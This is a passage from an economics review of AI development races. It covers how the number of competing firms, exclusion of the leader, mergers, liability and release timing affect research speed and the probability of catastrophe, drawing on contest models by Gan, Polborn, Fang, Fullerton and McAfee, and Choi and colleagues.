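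The difference has two causes. A firm that speeds up raises the risk of catastrophe for each of its N − 1 rivals as much as for itself, but it ignores the risk to them. This hazard externality raises the hurdle from r to Nr, adding 0.50 percentage points when there are three firms. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 points, because a firm that speeds up takes some of its rivals' chance of winning, which is a gain for the firm but not for the industry.

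Both parts grow with the number of firms. Each new competitor reduces the share of the danger that any one firm controls, but that firm loses as much to discounting as before, so Nr rises by r. Each firm also has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize's share of the industry's total value, π, falls as more businesses worth B join, but too slowly to cancel the rise in N − 1.

### From two firms to five

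| | Hurdle (per cent a month) | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing firms | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing firms | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing firms | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five racing firms | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

In this table, a race with fewer competitors is slower and safer, but the benefit depends heavily on where the limit is set. Reducing the number of firms from five to three lowers the probability of catastrophe by 6 percentage points, and reducing it from three to two lowers the probability by 22. A single firm would face a hurdle of r, the same as under the common rule, so going from two firms to one would lower the probability by another 47 points. The results are equally bad with four or five firms because the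 firms have already moved everything except the safety share into capability research.

The research share varies much more than the speed. When three firms compete instead of two, they devote more than four times as large a share of their computing power to research but finish less than ten months earlier. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. A firm that holds back also benefits later from the growth of its computing power, which doubles every six months.

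Limiting the number of firms is only one way to slow this race. With three firms still competing, halving κ, so that a lead counts for half as much, lowers the probability of catastrophe to 49 per cent, which is slightly better than removing one firm. Requiring every firm to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research lowers it to 54 per cent, even though the firms respond by raising their research share to 75 per cent, the most the requirement allows. A common rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would lower it to 47 per cent.

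Gan also asks how much of the danger comes from the contest and how much from the hazard externality. If the prize goes to a firm chosen at random, so that speed earns nothing, three firms run a 12 per cent risk, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the contest stays but each firm takes full account of the danger it creates, the risk is 33 per cent, and then removing the contest closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's contribution therefore depends on which force is removed first, and the average of the two results is 65 per cent. The forces strengthen each other because a firm that bears only a third of the danger is three times as willing to take risks for the prize. Both would disappear if every firm published its findings immediately, since no firm could then get ahead, but real publications are late and incomplete.

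### When one firm slows down alone

If one of the three firms cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would achieve. Gan expects even less from the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

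In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But in Gan's model, the response to a small amount of restraint depends on the number of firms, N. If the firms start level, rivals slow down when the prize is worth more than N(N−2) times B and speed up when it is worth less. With two firms that threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three firms the prize must be worth more than 3B for rivals to slow down, and with five it must be worth more than 15B.

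Extra speed improves a firm's odds most when its chance of winning is near a half. When one of two equal firms slows down, the other becomes the favourite and gains less from pulling further ahead. When one of five equal firms slows down, the chance of winning for each of the others rises from a fifth towards a half, so each gains more from extra speed. Firms in a smaller field could therefore be more likely to slow down when a rival does, which is a separate argument for limiting the number of competitors.

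### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 18 months and the 75 per cent for three firms are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing firms would devote half of their computing power to research. Only the other rows of the table are results. Gan describes the exercise as a scenario and does not claim to estimate the risk of catastrophe.

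To choose κ, Gan also had to assume a size for the prize, because a small prize that depends strongly on speed can produce the same three-firm race as a large one that depends weakly on it. This assumption has little effect on the comparison with two firms. If Gan had assumed a prize worth a quarter of the industry's value and fitted κ to match, the two-firm hurdle would be 5.5 per cent instead of 5.0. With a prize worth three quarters, it would be 4.6 per cent.

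The assumed level of danger matters much more. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe for three racing firms, the figure the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Under the common rule, the probability is then 3.8 per cent, so the gap is 21 percentage points instead of 69. A month of delay is worth less when the danger is lower, and the hurdle for three firms falls to 1.7 per cent a month, 6.9 times the common rule's. The contest now accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second, an average of 44 per cent.

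Firms still race harder in this version when they have more rivals. The formula gives a hurdle of about 1.1 per cent for two firms and 2.3 per cent for four. But fitting the model to the lower risk makes the contest very mild, with a one-year lead raising a firm's odds against a rival by only about 12 per cent. If the contest were as sharp as in the main version, two firms would have a hurdle of 5.0 per cent, and V would be below that at any speed. Both would race as fast as they could, as three would, so removing the third firm would not slow the others. The benefit of going from three firms to two therefore depends on danger and competition being roughly balanced, with firms worried enough about the danger to respond to a small change in their incentives.

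If the takeoff period lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes three firms settle on a 50 per cent research share, because the danger in each month is then so high that getting through the period quickly becomes attractive. The model also stops at the end of the takeoff period and assumes that the danger ends then.

Other assumptions limit how much the model can show about real companies. Firms cannot change their research share when they see a rival pull ahead, and they earn nothing from customers during the race, although customers pay for much of a real company's computing. Computing power also grows at the same rate whatever the firms do, so the model cannot be used to predict how much they would invest. The work is a preprint by one author, who reports using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and then checking all of the output. The paper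 is most useful as a careful account of how the forces interact, and its numbers show how large those forces could be.

### What happens to a departing firm's resources and risk

Limiting the number of competitors frees the chips and researchers that an excluded firm would have used, and it may also remove a source of danger. The models make different assumptions about both. In the fixed-pool result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the remaining firms divide up all of the departing firm's resources. In Gan's model, the departing firm's computing power disappears and the other firms' resources stay the same.

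Gan's main version also makes the unusual assumption that, if all firms work at the same pace, the industry's total hazard is the same for any number of firms. When one of three firms leaves, each of the other two therefore becomes responsible for half of the danger instead of a third, even though neither has changed what it is doing, and both become more careful. Gan chose this assumption to isolate the effect on incentives, and says it is not an estimate of how an additional project would change the physical risk. The assumption might suit a danger that comes from the existence of a certain level of technology, whoever has it, but it suits accidents less well, since five companies that each train a dangerous model have five opportunities to lose control of one.

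For that case Gan offers a variant in which each firm's research carries a fixed hazard, equal to what one of three firms carries in the main version. A departing firm then takes its danger with it, and those that remain have no new reason for care. The hurdle becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π,

where π still falls as firms join. Solving the calibrated model with this hurdle gives approximately the following results.

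| Fixed hazard per firm | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms | 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurdle (per cent a month) | 7.5 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Research share | 35% | 50% | 44% | 35% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 56% | 75% | 83% | 87% |

Beyond three firms, each additional competitor makes the others slow down. A firm in a large field has a small chance of winning, and a month's lead raises that chance by 1.2 percentage points with five firms, compared with 1.7 with three, while the danger the firm itself creates stays the same. Total risk still rises because more firms are creating danger. In Gan's calibrated cases, it rises at every step from one firm to five, but Gan does not claim that it must always do so.

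In this variant, firms behave the same whether there are two of them or five. The probability of catastrophe is lower with two (56 per cent) than with five (87 per cent) only because there are fewer dangerous projects. Under the main assumption, by contrast, going from three firms to two helps only because each firm cuts its research share from 50 per cent to 11 per cent. A regulator who believed the variant would therefore want to make sure that a merger closed one of the two research programmes. If the merged company kept both running, there might be as many sources of accidents as before.

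In Gan's model, the departing firm's computing power makes surprisingly little difference to how fast the remaining firms progress. If the third firm handed its chips to the other two, each would have 50 per cent more. In the main version, each would still want to progress at the pace where V equals 5.0 per cent, which takes the same amount of research computing as before. Research would therefore use 7 per cent of each firm's computing power instead of 11 per cent, and the rest would serve customers. Only a firm already progressing as fast as its chips allowed would use the extra ones to go faster.

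Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a different result because firms in their model can spend resources only on speed and safety. Resources inherited from a closed firm always bring AGI sooner, but they increase safety only below the critical number of firms. If the industry is still above that number after a firm has closed, retiring its chips would be safer than letting the other firms buy them. Below that number, a transfer would make AGI safer when it arrives but would also bring it sooner. A licensing scheme that didn't cover the closed firm's assets would probably lead to a transfer, since its former rivals are the obvious buyers.

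### When only the most reckless firm counts

A third possibility is that the danger depends only on the least careful firm. Polborn (2025) studies this case in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* and finds that the danger is greatest with two competitors. He later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* with two others, so the two papers' conclusions reflect different assumptions more than different schools of thought.

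In the earlier model, each competitor chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown threshold it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The danger depends only on the loosest choice, so a competitor that is stricter than another gives up power without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all of them therefore choose the same level. If nobody crosses the threshold, they compete for a prize under a version of the lottery rule in which an exponent α determines how much an advantage counts.

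Competitors have less incentive to be reckless when there are more of them. Suppose that N competitors are at the same level and one loosens its restrictions slightly. Its chance of winning rises in proportion to α(N−1)/N², the factor that also governs spending per firm in the lottery contest. For a given α, this factor shrinks as competitors are added, with (N−1)/N² falling from 0.25 for two competitors to 0.16 for five, because a small advantage is less likely to decide a contest among many. The expected loss from loosening restrictions hardly changes, since a catastrophe is equally bad for a competitor however many rivals it has.

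Polborn works out an example in which the danger rises steadily as restrictions loosen. If winning is worth π to the most eager competitor, on a scale where a catastrophe costs 1, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1/(1 + N²(1 + π/N)/((N−1)απ)).

With π = 0.1 and α = 3, this is 6.7 per cent for two competitors, 6.1 per cent for three and 4.5 per cent for five. With α = 30, so that a small advantage is nearly decisive, the figures are 42, 39 and 32 per cent. Cutting the number of competitors from five to two therefore increases the danger, but cutting it to one removes the danger, because a competitor with no rivals would take no risk.

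These figures describe the best outcome the competitors can hope for. Everyone being as reckless as possible is also an equilibrium, because no single competitor can then reduce the danger by holding back. The result about the number of competitors also requires that no competitor value winning more than it fears a catastrophe. Polborn expects the main findings to hold if competitors also have to pay for a more powerful technology, at least when they value the prize about equally.

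Which competitor leaves matters even more here than how many remain. If α = 3 and there are three competitors, one of whom values winning at 0.3 and the others at 0.1, the probability of catastrophe is 15.4 per cent. Removing one of the two less eager competitors raises it to 16.4 per cent, while removing the most eager lowers it to 6.7 per cent. A regulator would have to identify the most eager competitor in advance, but that competitor would have a strong reason to look like the others when applying for a licence.

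Polborn reaches the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues because the two models make different assumptions about who can cause a catastrophe. In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, only the winner's carelessness does harm, so a team that expects to lose has little reason for caution. In Polborn's model, a careless competitor can cause a catastrophe without winning, so having more rivals does not protect it from its own mistakes. The 2013 assumption fits a danger that appears only when someone completes a decisive system, while Polborn's fits dangers that can arise at any company along the way, such as losing control of a model during testing.

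## The case that fewer competitors can mean more spending and more speed

Armstrong, Gan and Polborn all study how much safety a firm will give up to win. Most economists who work on contests have instead asked how an organiser can get contestants to work harder. One of their answers is to admit fewer contestants, and sometimes to exclude the strongest. If this also holds for AI companies, closing one of them could make the others spend more and move faster.

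In the all-pay auction described earlier, the firms were equally strong, and on average their total spending equaled the value of the prize, regardless of how many competed. Real AI companies differ in strength, and the results change considerably when one is stronger than the rest.

### A strong firm and its discouraged rivals

Suppose three firms with complete information value the prize at 100, 40 and 39. Their valuations might differ because they would earn different amounts by winning or, as Baye and colleagues point out in their 1996 paper, because they differ in ability. A firm that gets the same progress for less money behaves exactly like a firm that values the prize more. If winning is worth 100 to every firm, a valuation of 40 means that a firm pays 2.5 times as much for each unit of progress as the firm with a valuation of 100, and the bids then measure progress instead of money.

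Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studied contests of this kind among lobbyists. The firm with the second-highest valuation, v₂, will never bid more than v₂, because it would lose money even if it won. The firm with the highest valuation, v₁, can therefore win for certain by bidding just over v₂, so it can count on a profit of v₁ − v₂, or 60 in the example. The second firm's bids go down to almost zero, where it almost never wins, so it expects no profit.

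As before, each firm bids at random, and it does so only if all the bids it might make are equally profitable. Write G₁(b) and G₂(b) for the probabilities that the strongest and the second firm bid at most b. A bid of b by one firm wins if the other bids less, so

v₁ · G₂(b) − b = v₁ − v₂, and v₂ · G₁(b) − b = 0.

Solving these gives

G₁(b) = b/v₂ and G₂(b) = (v₁ − v₂ + b)/v₁, for b between 0 and v₂.

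In the example, the strongest firm is equally likely to bid anything from 0 to 40, so it bids 20 on average. The second firm bids zero 60 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves like the strongest, so it averages 8. In general the strongest firm's average is v₂/2 and the second firm's is v₂/v₁ times that, so total spending averages

(v₂/2)(1 + v₂/v₁),

which is 28 here. The highest bid averages v₂/2 + v₂²/(6v₁), or 22.7, and the strongest firm wins 80 per cent of the time.

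The third firm stays out. If it bid b, it would beat the strongest firm with probability b/40, so it would expect to win only 39b/40, less than the b it paid, even if the second firm did not compete.

The leader values the prize at 100 but spends only 20 on average trying to win it. The second firm usually gives up because its rival is much stronger, so the leader doesn't need to spend much. Hillman and Riley use the model to explain why so few groups lobby actively for political favours, and why they spend so little compared with what the favours are worth.

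### Removing the strongest firm

Without the firm that values the prize most, the other two are almost evenly matched and neither has much reason to give up. The same formulas, with 40 and 39 as the two highest valuations, give expected total spending of 38.5 and an expected highest bid of 25.8. These are 38 per cent and 14 per cent higher, respectively, than with all three firms.

The exclusion principle says that barring the competitor who values the prize most can raise total effort in an all-pay auction. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries derived it in *Rigging the lobbying process* (1993) for a politician who collects campaign contributions from lobbyists but cannot openly sell the favour they want. The politician may do best by refusing to deal with the lobbyists who value the favour most.

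Removing the leader raises spending more if the firms differ in ability rather than in what they would earn. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each of the three firms. With the leader present, the two active firms spend 20 each on average, because the second firm makes less progress but pays more per unit of it. Without the leader, the remaining two spend about 49 each. Total spending rises from 40 to 97.5, but the progress of whichever firm is in front rises only from 22.7 to 25.8.

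Removing the leader can raise both spending and speed even when its lead is small. If the two followers value the prize at 40 and 39, removing the leader raises total spending when the leader values the prize at more than about 43, and raises the expected highest bid when that value is more than about 46. But a third firm must be close behind the second. If the first two firms value the prize at 100 and 40, the third must value it at more than 31 for total spending to rise and more than 35 for the expected highest bid to rise. If the third firm values it at 33, removing the leader makes the industry spend more but makes its front-runner slower.

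Removing a weaker firm often changes nothing, since the third firm in the example was not spending anyway. It can matter when a leader faces several equally strong challengers. Baye and colleagues (1996) analyze a case with many equilibria in which, on the scale used here, one firm is at 100 and two are at 50. If one challenger always stays out, total spending averages 37.5 and the leader's bid averages 25. If both challengers behave alike, the averages are 36.2 and 22.4. Removing one challenger therefore either changes nothing or slightly increases total spending and the leader's speed.

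An organiser can sometimes use the exclusion principle without knowing which firm to turn away, as Menicucci (2006) shows in *Banning bidders from all-pay auctions*. In the model, the bidders know each other's valuations, but the organiser is slightly unsure of them and cannot tell the bidders apart in advance. For some patterns of uncertainty, the organiser still gains by picking two bidders at random and excluding the rest.

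Suppose, for example, that each of five firms has a 1 per cent chance of being strong, which means valuing the prize at 100, and otherwise values it at 40. If the organiser admits all five, there is a 4.8 per cent chance that exactly one is strong. That firm discourages the others, and total spending is 28 or less, compared with 40 when no firm is strong. Two strong firms would raise the total to 100, but the chance of this is only about one in a thousand. Total spending averages at most 39.5. If the organiser instead admits two firms chosen at random, the chance of exactly one strong firm is only 2 per cent, and total spending averages 39.8.

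That gain is too small to base a policy on. The change in the leader's speed is larger. When the firms are all equal at 40, which happens 95 per cent of the time, cutting the field from five to two raises the expected highest bid from 22.2 to 26.7.

### Why sponsors of research invite few firms

Governments and companies sometimes run research tournaments, in which several firms work on a problem and the best solution wins a prize. Economists who study these tournaments have often recommended admitting only a few firms, frequently two. Not all of their reasons imply that an AI race with fewer companies would be faster.

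One reason is that a firm with many rivals accepts a weaker idea. The hiring contest in *Search Contests* illustrates this if we treat each candidate as an idea that a firm pays to test. Suppose that one test costs 1 per cent of the prize. With two firms, each keeps testing until it finds an idea in the top 2 per cent, which takes 50 tests on average. With five firms, each stops at an idea in the top 5 per cent, after 20 tests on average. The best idea found ranks, on average, 0.67 per cent from the top with two firms and 0.83 per cent from the top with five. A sponsor who cares only about the quality of the winning entry would therefore invite two. But if firms test one idea at a time, each of the two firms takes, on average, two and a half times as long as each of the five.

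Another reason is cost. In *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, Fullerton and McAfee (1996) model a sponsor who offers a prize P to firms that differ in how cheaply they can do research. Each unit of research is one draw from a pool of possible innovations, and the firm with the best draw wins. Every draw is equally likely to be the best, so this is a lottery contest, in which a firm's chance of winning equals its share of all the draws.

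Let zᵢ be firm i's research, cᵢ its cost per unit, and Z the total. Firm i does research up to the point where one more unit adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs, so that

P(Z − zᵢ)/Z² = cᵢ.

Adding this up over the m firms that do any research gives P(m − 1)/Z on the left and the sum of their costs on the right. Total research is therefore

Z = P(m − 1)/(c₁ + … + cₘ).

To get a fixed amount of research, Z, a sponsor must offer a bigger prize when fewer firms compete. If m firms all have the same cost c per unit of research, the prize must be Zcm/(m − 1). For research that costs 60, that is 120 with two firms, 90 with three and 75 with five. But the sponsor can charge firms to take part, and firms with fewer rivals will pay more because they expect larger profits. These fees recover everything the firms expect to earn, so the sponsor ends up paying for the research plus each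 firm's fixed setup cost. If setup costs 2 per firm, the tournament costs the sponsor 64 with two firms, 66 with three and 70 with five.

Fullerton and McAfee prove that having two firms is also cheapest for the sponsor when firms' costs differ, provided that the ratio of the least efficient firm's cost to the average cost does not fall as more firms enter. Leaving out the less efficient firms brings a further saving, because the sponsor does not have to pay for their more expensive research.

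When a buyer cannot charge firms to take part or check how hard they worked, the best design for a large class of contests is to have two suppliers innovate and then bid by naming the prize each would accept for its product. One rival is enough to keep a supplier from asking a high price for mediocre work, and each additional rival makes any firm's investment less likely to pay off. If one of the two is more efficient, the buyer should put it at a disadvantage so that the other keeps trying.

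In all these cases a sponsor chooses the prize or the rules, whereas no one sets the prize in the AI race. If the prize stays fixed, Fullerton and McAfee's formula implies that total research rises with every firm that finds it worthwhile to do any. With equal firms, cutting the field from three to two would leave total research unchanged only if the prize grew by a third, and for a cut from five to two it would have to grow by 60 per cent. The prize might grow somewhat, since the winner would have fewer competitors to share the market with. But the two-firm result is about how to buy research cheaply, and it does not imply that closing AI companies would produce more research.

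How the field shrinks also affects spending. Chiappinelli (2014), in *An Elimination Contest with Non-sunk Bids*, models a qualifying round followed by a final, both all-pay auctions, in which money spent on qualifying leaves less for the final. Only the strongest firm bids anything in the first round, and it secures its place cheaply. Total spending across the two rounds is lower than in a single contest open to everyone. This is a drawback for a sponsor who wants high spending, but a regulator trying to reduce the number of firms without setting off a spending race might consider it an advantage.

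### How much the result depends on small leads

The exclusion principle assumes that even the smallest lead wins. Fang (2002), in *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying*, solves the lottery contest for firms with different valuations and finds that the principle does not apply to that contest.

In a lottery contest, total spending falls when any active firm leaves, whether it is weak or strong. If total spending is X, a firm that values the prize at v spends enough to account for a share 1 − X/v of the total, or nothing if v is below X. The shares have to add up to one. When a firm leaves, the others' shares add up to less than one, and they grow only if X falls. With valuations of 100, 40 and 39, for example, X is 33.0, and the firms' shares are 67, 18 and 15 per cent.

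| Valuations 100, 40 and 39 | All-pay auction: expected total spending | All-pay auction: expected highest bid | Lottery contest: total spending | Lottery contest: largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three firms | 28.0 | 22.7 | 33.0 | 22.1 |
| Without the weakest | 28.0 | 22.7 | 28.6 | 20.4 |
| Without the second | 27.1 | 22.0 | 28.1 | 20.2 |
| Without the strongest | 38.5 | 25.8 | 19.7 | 10.0 |

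Under the lottery rule, removing the strongest firm cuts total spending by 40 per cent and the largest budget by more than half. The remaining firms spend more, about 10 each instead of 5 or 6, but their combined increase is much smaller than what the leader spent. Removing the weakest firm also reduces spending in the lottery contest, but makes no difference in the all-pay auction.

Real races probably fall between these two rules. Corchón models the cases in between by raising spending to some power in the lottery contest.

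| Power | Chance of winning for a firm that outspends one rival by 10% | Total spending, all three firms | Total spending without the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lottery contest) | 52% | 33.0 | 19.7 |
| 1.5 | 54% | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| 2 | 55% | 28.0 | 38.5 |
| No limit (all-pay auction) | 100% | 28.0 | 38.5 |

With these valuations, removing the leader raises total spending once the power is above about 1.5. At a power of 2, expected total spending already matches that of the all-pay auction, even though a firm that outspends its rival by 10 per cent still loses 45 per cent of the time. The exclusion principle can therefore hold even when luck plays a large part, provided that larger differences in spending affect the odds strongly enough. At a power of 2, a firm that spends twice as much as its rival wins 80 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent in the simple lottery contest,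 and this is enough to discourage a weak firm from competing with a strong one.

The claim about speed holds under narrower conditions than the claim about total spending. At a power of 1.5, removing the leader leaves total spending unchanged but cuts the largest budget from about 21 to 15. At a power of 2, the largest budget still falls slightly, from 20 to 19.5. If the pace of progress depends on the best-funded firm, removing the leader speeds up the race only when leads are more decisive than they are at a power of 2.

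In AI, a company with twice the compute will probably train the better model most of the time, which suggests a high power. But an unexpected research idea can put a smaller company ahead for a while, and customers often use several companies' models at once.

Fang also compares the two rules when an authority limits how much each competitor may spend. In an all-pay auction between two firms that value the prize at 100 and 40, a limit of 19 leads both to spend exactly 19. The weaker firm now wins half the time, so its expected winnings of 20 exceed the 19 it spends, and it no longer gives up. Average total spending rises from 28 to 38, although the average highest bid falls from 22.7 to 19. Fang shows that a limit cannot increase total spending in this way in a lottery contest.

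### Who awards the prize

Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, object to a different assumption, that the organiser must give the prize to the highest bidder. They argue that the exclusion principle holds only because of this rule, and that an organiser who could choose another would never want to exclude the strongest competitor.

Under the proposed rule, the strongest bidder wins only if it beats everyone else by a set margin. Otherwise the prize goes to the highest bidder among the rest. With valuations of 100 and 40, the organiser can set the margin at just under 60. The second firm still bids 8 on average. The strongest firm adds the whole margin to its usual bid because it still makes a small profit, and it bids 80 on average. Total spending is 88, compared with 28 under the ordinary rule and 38.5 if the organiser excludes the strongest firm. The organiser benefits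 from the strongest firm's higher valuation while keeping the weaker firm in the contest as a threat.

This objection is strong against the exclusion principle as advice to an organiser, but weaker against it as a prediction about AI companies. Customers and investors provide most of the rewards in the AI race, and no organiser can tell them to choose the second-best model unless the best one leads by a certain margin. A regulator who can only decide which companies may operate faces a problem closer to the original one.

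Markets can have a margin of their own, however, which usually favours the company that already has the customers. A business that has built its products on one company's model may not switch to a slightly better one. If the second firm in the example has to beat the leader by more than 20 to win, total spending falls from 28 to 11, because the second firm gives up more often and the leader can spend even less. A regulator that makes it easier for customers to switch might therefore speed up the race, even if that is good for customers.

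Gale and Stegeman add that their conclusion partly holds when competitors have private information. If competitors look alike in advance and their valuations are independent, the organiser should include as many as possible. If they look different, the organiser may benefit from handicapping some of them but not from excluding them.

### If the aim is a slower race

Lopsided races become attractive to a regulator who wants less speed. Suppose two firms compete in an all-pay auction in which the leader values the prize at 100 and the follower gradually gets stronger.

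| Follower's valuation (leader at 100) | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total spending | 28 | 48 | 72 | 100 |
| Expected highest bid | 22.7 | 36.0 | 50.7 | 66.7 |

The leader's speed almost triples between the first column and the last, although the leader is the same. In the all-pay auction, two evenly matched firms are the worst case for anyone who wants the front-runner to slow down, because a third equal firm would lower the highest bid again. Under the lottery rule, three equal firms are worse than two, but two equal firms still spend 50 in total, far more than the 28.6 that firms at 100 and 40 spend.

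This makes some ways of reducing the number of companies look risky. If the firms that value the prize at 40 and 39 merged, and the merged firm valued it at 79, total spending would rise from 28 to 71 and the expected highest bid from 22.7 to 50. In the lottery contest, total spending would also rise, from 33 to 44. Valuations may not simply add up in a merger, but these figures would still rise as long as the merged firm was much stronger than either of its parts. A merger of followers is also dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, for the separate reason that it shrinks the leader's margin for safety.

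Shutting down or suspending the leader is the other risky case. A regulator might do this after a serious accident, or the leader might stop voluntarily, hoping to set an example. If leads are decisive and the next two firms are close together, firms that had been holding back would then have a reason to compete hard. If luck plays a large part, the race would slow down. Refusing licences to weak companies would neither speed up nor slow the race much when leads are decisive, because those companies were hardly competing.

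The advice to avoid close races may not apply in every case. Many studies have found that contestants try hardest when the organiser levels the playing field, but Fu and Wu show that this result comes from limited settings and does not hold in general. A regulator therefore cannot assume that making a race more lopsided will always reduce effort, particularly when there are more than two firms and luck plays a large part.

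In these models, every competitor also starts from zero. A real leader has AI models, data and trained staff that its rivals lack, so shutting it down would immediately set back the frontier unless a competitor got those assets. The remaining firms might spend more from then on and still need a year or two to reach the leader's old position. Whether the race became faster overall would depend on how far ahead the leader was and how long the extra spending lasted.

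None of these models lets a firm choose how careful to be, so they support conclusions about safety only with an added assumption. For example, if danger begins once any firm bids more than 30, removing the strongest of the three firms in the all-pay auction raises the chance of danger from 33 to 40 per cent.

Under a different assumption, removing the leader can make the race much safer. In the earlier example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams' capabilities are 3.0, 2.6 and 2.0. Removing the strongest team widens the lead from 0.4 to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster from 20 per cent to zero. If the third team's capability had been 2.5, the removal would have shrunk the lead to 0.1 and raised the chance of disaster to 80 per cent. In both kinds of model, a regulator considering removing the leader has to look first at the gap between the two firms behind it.

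## The case for keeping several competitors

Rivals can benefit each other and the public in ways that the contests described so far leave out. When one company's new model causes an accident, the others can learn from it before they release their own. If one company's approach to safety fails, another's may work. A company with rivals also cannot easily turn its technology into political power. People who want to keep several competitors can therefore accept Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that fragmentation makes firms less careful and still think that a smaller field would be worse.

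### Learning from a rival's release

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, ask when two competing firms will release a technology that might be unsafe. In their two-period model, each firm can release its technology in the first period, or spend that period on beta testing and decide in the second whether to release it. A firm with the market to itself earns 100 per period from a safe technology. An unsafe technology causes an accident as soon as a firm releases it. The firm then pays a liability L and withdraws the technology, which prevents further harm. Testing detects an unsafe technology with probability β and never raises a false alarm.

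If both firms are on the market, each has half the customers, and with them half the profit or half the liability. A firm that releases a safe technology first keeps a share k of the market after the other arrives. This share is more than half, because customers find it costly to switch and the early firm has already used their data to improve its product. Each technology is unsafe with probability λ. The two risks may be correlated, since AI companies use similar methods, and ρ measures the correlation. It runs from 0, when the risks are independent, to 1, when the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. The chance that both are safe is

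(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

Suppose λ is 10 per cent, L is 1,000, ρ is 0.5, k is 70 per cent, and the two periods count equally. Testing is perfect, so the firms learn nothing more from an early release than from a test. An early release also loses money in the first period, when the expected profit is 90 and the expected liability is 100. The firms' combined return is highest if both wait, in which case each expects 47 over the two periods. But if only one releases early, it expects 54 and its rival expects 30. If both release early, each expects 42. Each firm therefore does better by releasing early whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had waited, which Choi and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

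The gain from going first is the chance that both technologies are safe, times k − ½, times the profit of 100. In the example it is 17, which exceeds the first-period loss of 10. If k, the share of the market that the first firm keeps, were only 60 per cent, the gain would be 8.6. A firm would then release early only if it expected the other to do so, because two firms that release together split the loss. Both releasing and both waiting would be equilibria, and fear of missing out could decide which one occurred. If the share were below about 56 per cent, both firms would wait.

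A race is more likely when the firms' risks are more correlated. A firm benefits from its lead only if the other firm also has a safe technology to bring to market, and correlation makes it more likely that both do.

### When each firm waits for the other

With imperfect tests, an early release can reveal a danger that testing missed. Suppose testing detects only 75 per cent of unsafe technologies, and the two technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. One release then shows both firms whether their technologies are safe. The table gives one firm's expected profit, with λ and k as before.

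| Liability | Both release early | This firm releases alone | Only the rival releases | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 | 53 | 27 | 23 | Both release early |
| 1,300 | 25 | 23 | 27 | 17 | One releases, the other waits |
| 1,500 | 15 | 3 | 27 | 12 | Both wait |

Supporters of keeping several competitors hope for the outcome in the middle row, where one firm tries out the technology while the other watches and enters only if nothing goes wrong.

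At a liability of 1,500, each firm would like the other to release first. Together they would earn 30 if one released early and 24 if both waited, but the firm that released would get only 3 of the 30, so neither does. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. In another version they solve, liability equals one period's profit and the risks are only partly correlated. The market can then go from racing to insufficient entry as the chance of an unsafe technology rises. Once that chance exceeds about 73 per cent, no firm releases early, and early release would not raise their joint profit.

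"Insufficient" here refers to the firms' joint profit, which leaves out harm to everyone else. Choi and colleagues show that if an accident does enough harm and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. In the example, if customers gain as much from a safe technology as the firms do, this holds when an accident does more than 3,200 of harm. So if an accident would be catastrophic, waiting for a rival to go first is best for society, provided the rival also waits.

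### What a merged firm would do

The best reply to the argument about learning is that a single firm can learn from its own releases. Choi and colleagues do not model mergers, but their benchmark is the pair of first-period decisions that maximizes the two firms' joint profit, and a merged firm would also aim to maximize that profit. In the example with perfect testing, the merged firm would wait, so the merger would end the race.

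The benchmark is a less reliable guide when tests are imperfect. In it, the firms coordinate their first-period decisions, but each then acts on its own private test result, whereas a merged firm would know all of its results. In the bottom row of the table, a merged firm would expect 52.5 from testing the technology once and then deciding, and 30 from releasing early, so it would wait, as the two rivals do. The finding of insufficient entry does not show that a merged firm would experiment more.

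Avoiding a race does not guarantee good timing either. Choi and colleagues find that a monopolist's timing matches society's only when

L = D/(1 + C),

where D is the total harm from an accident and C is what customers gain from a safe technology, both measured in units of the firm's profit. In other words, the harm that the firm does not pay for must bear the same ratio to its liability as the customers' gain bears to its profit.

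Suppose customers and the firm each gain 100, and testing again detects 75 per cent of unsafe technologies. If an accident causes 2,000 of harm, the right liability is 1,000, and the firm releases early, as society would want. If the firm were liable for the full 2,000, it would wait too long, because it would bear all the harm but receive only half the benefit. If an accident causes 3,000 of harm, society would prefer to wait, but a firm liable for only 1,000 would still release early. The condition may be impossible to meet for the largest catastrophes, since no company can pay more than it owns.

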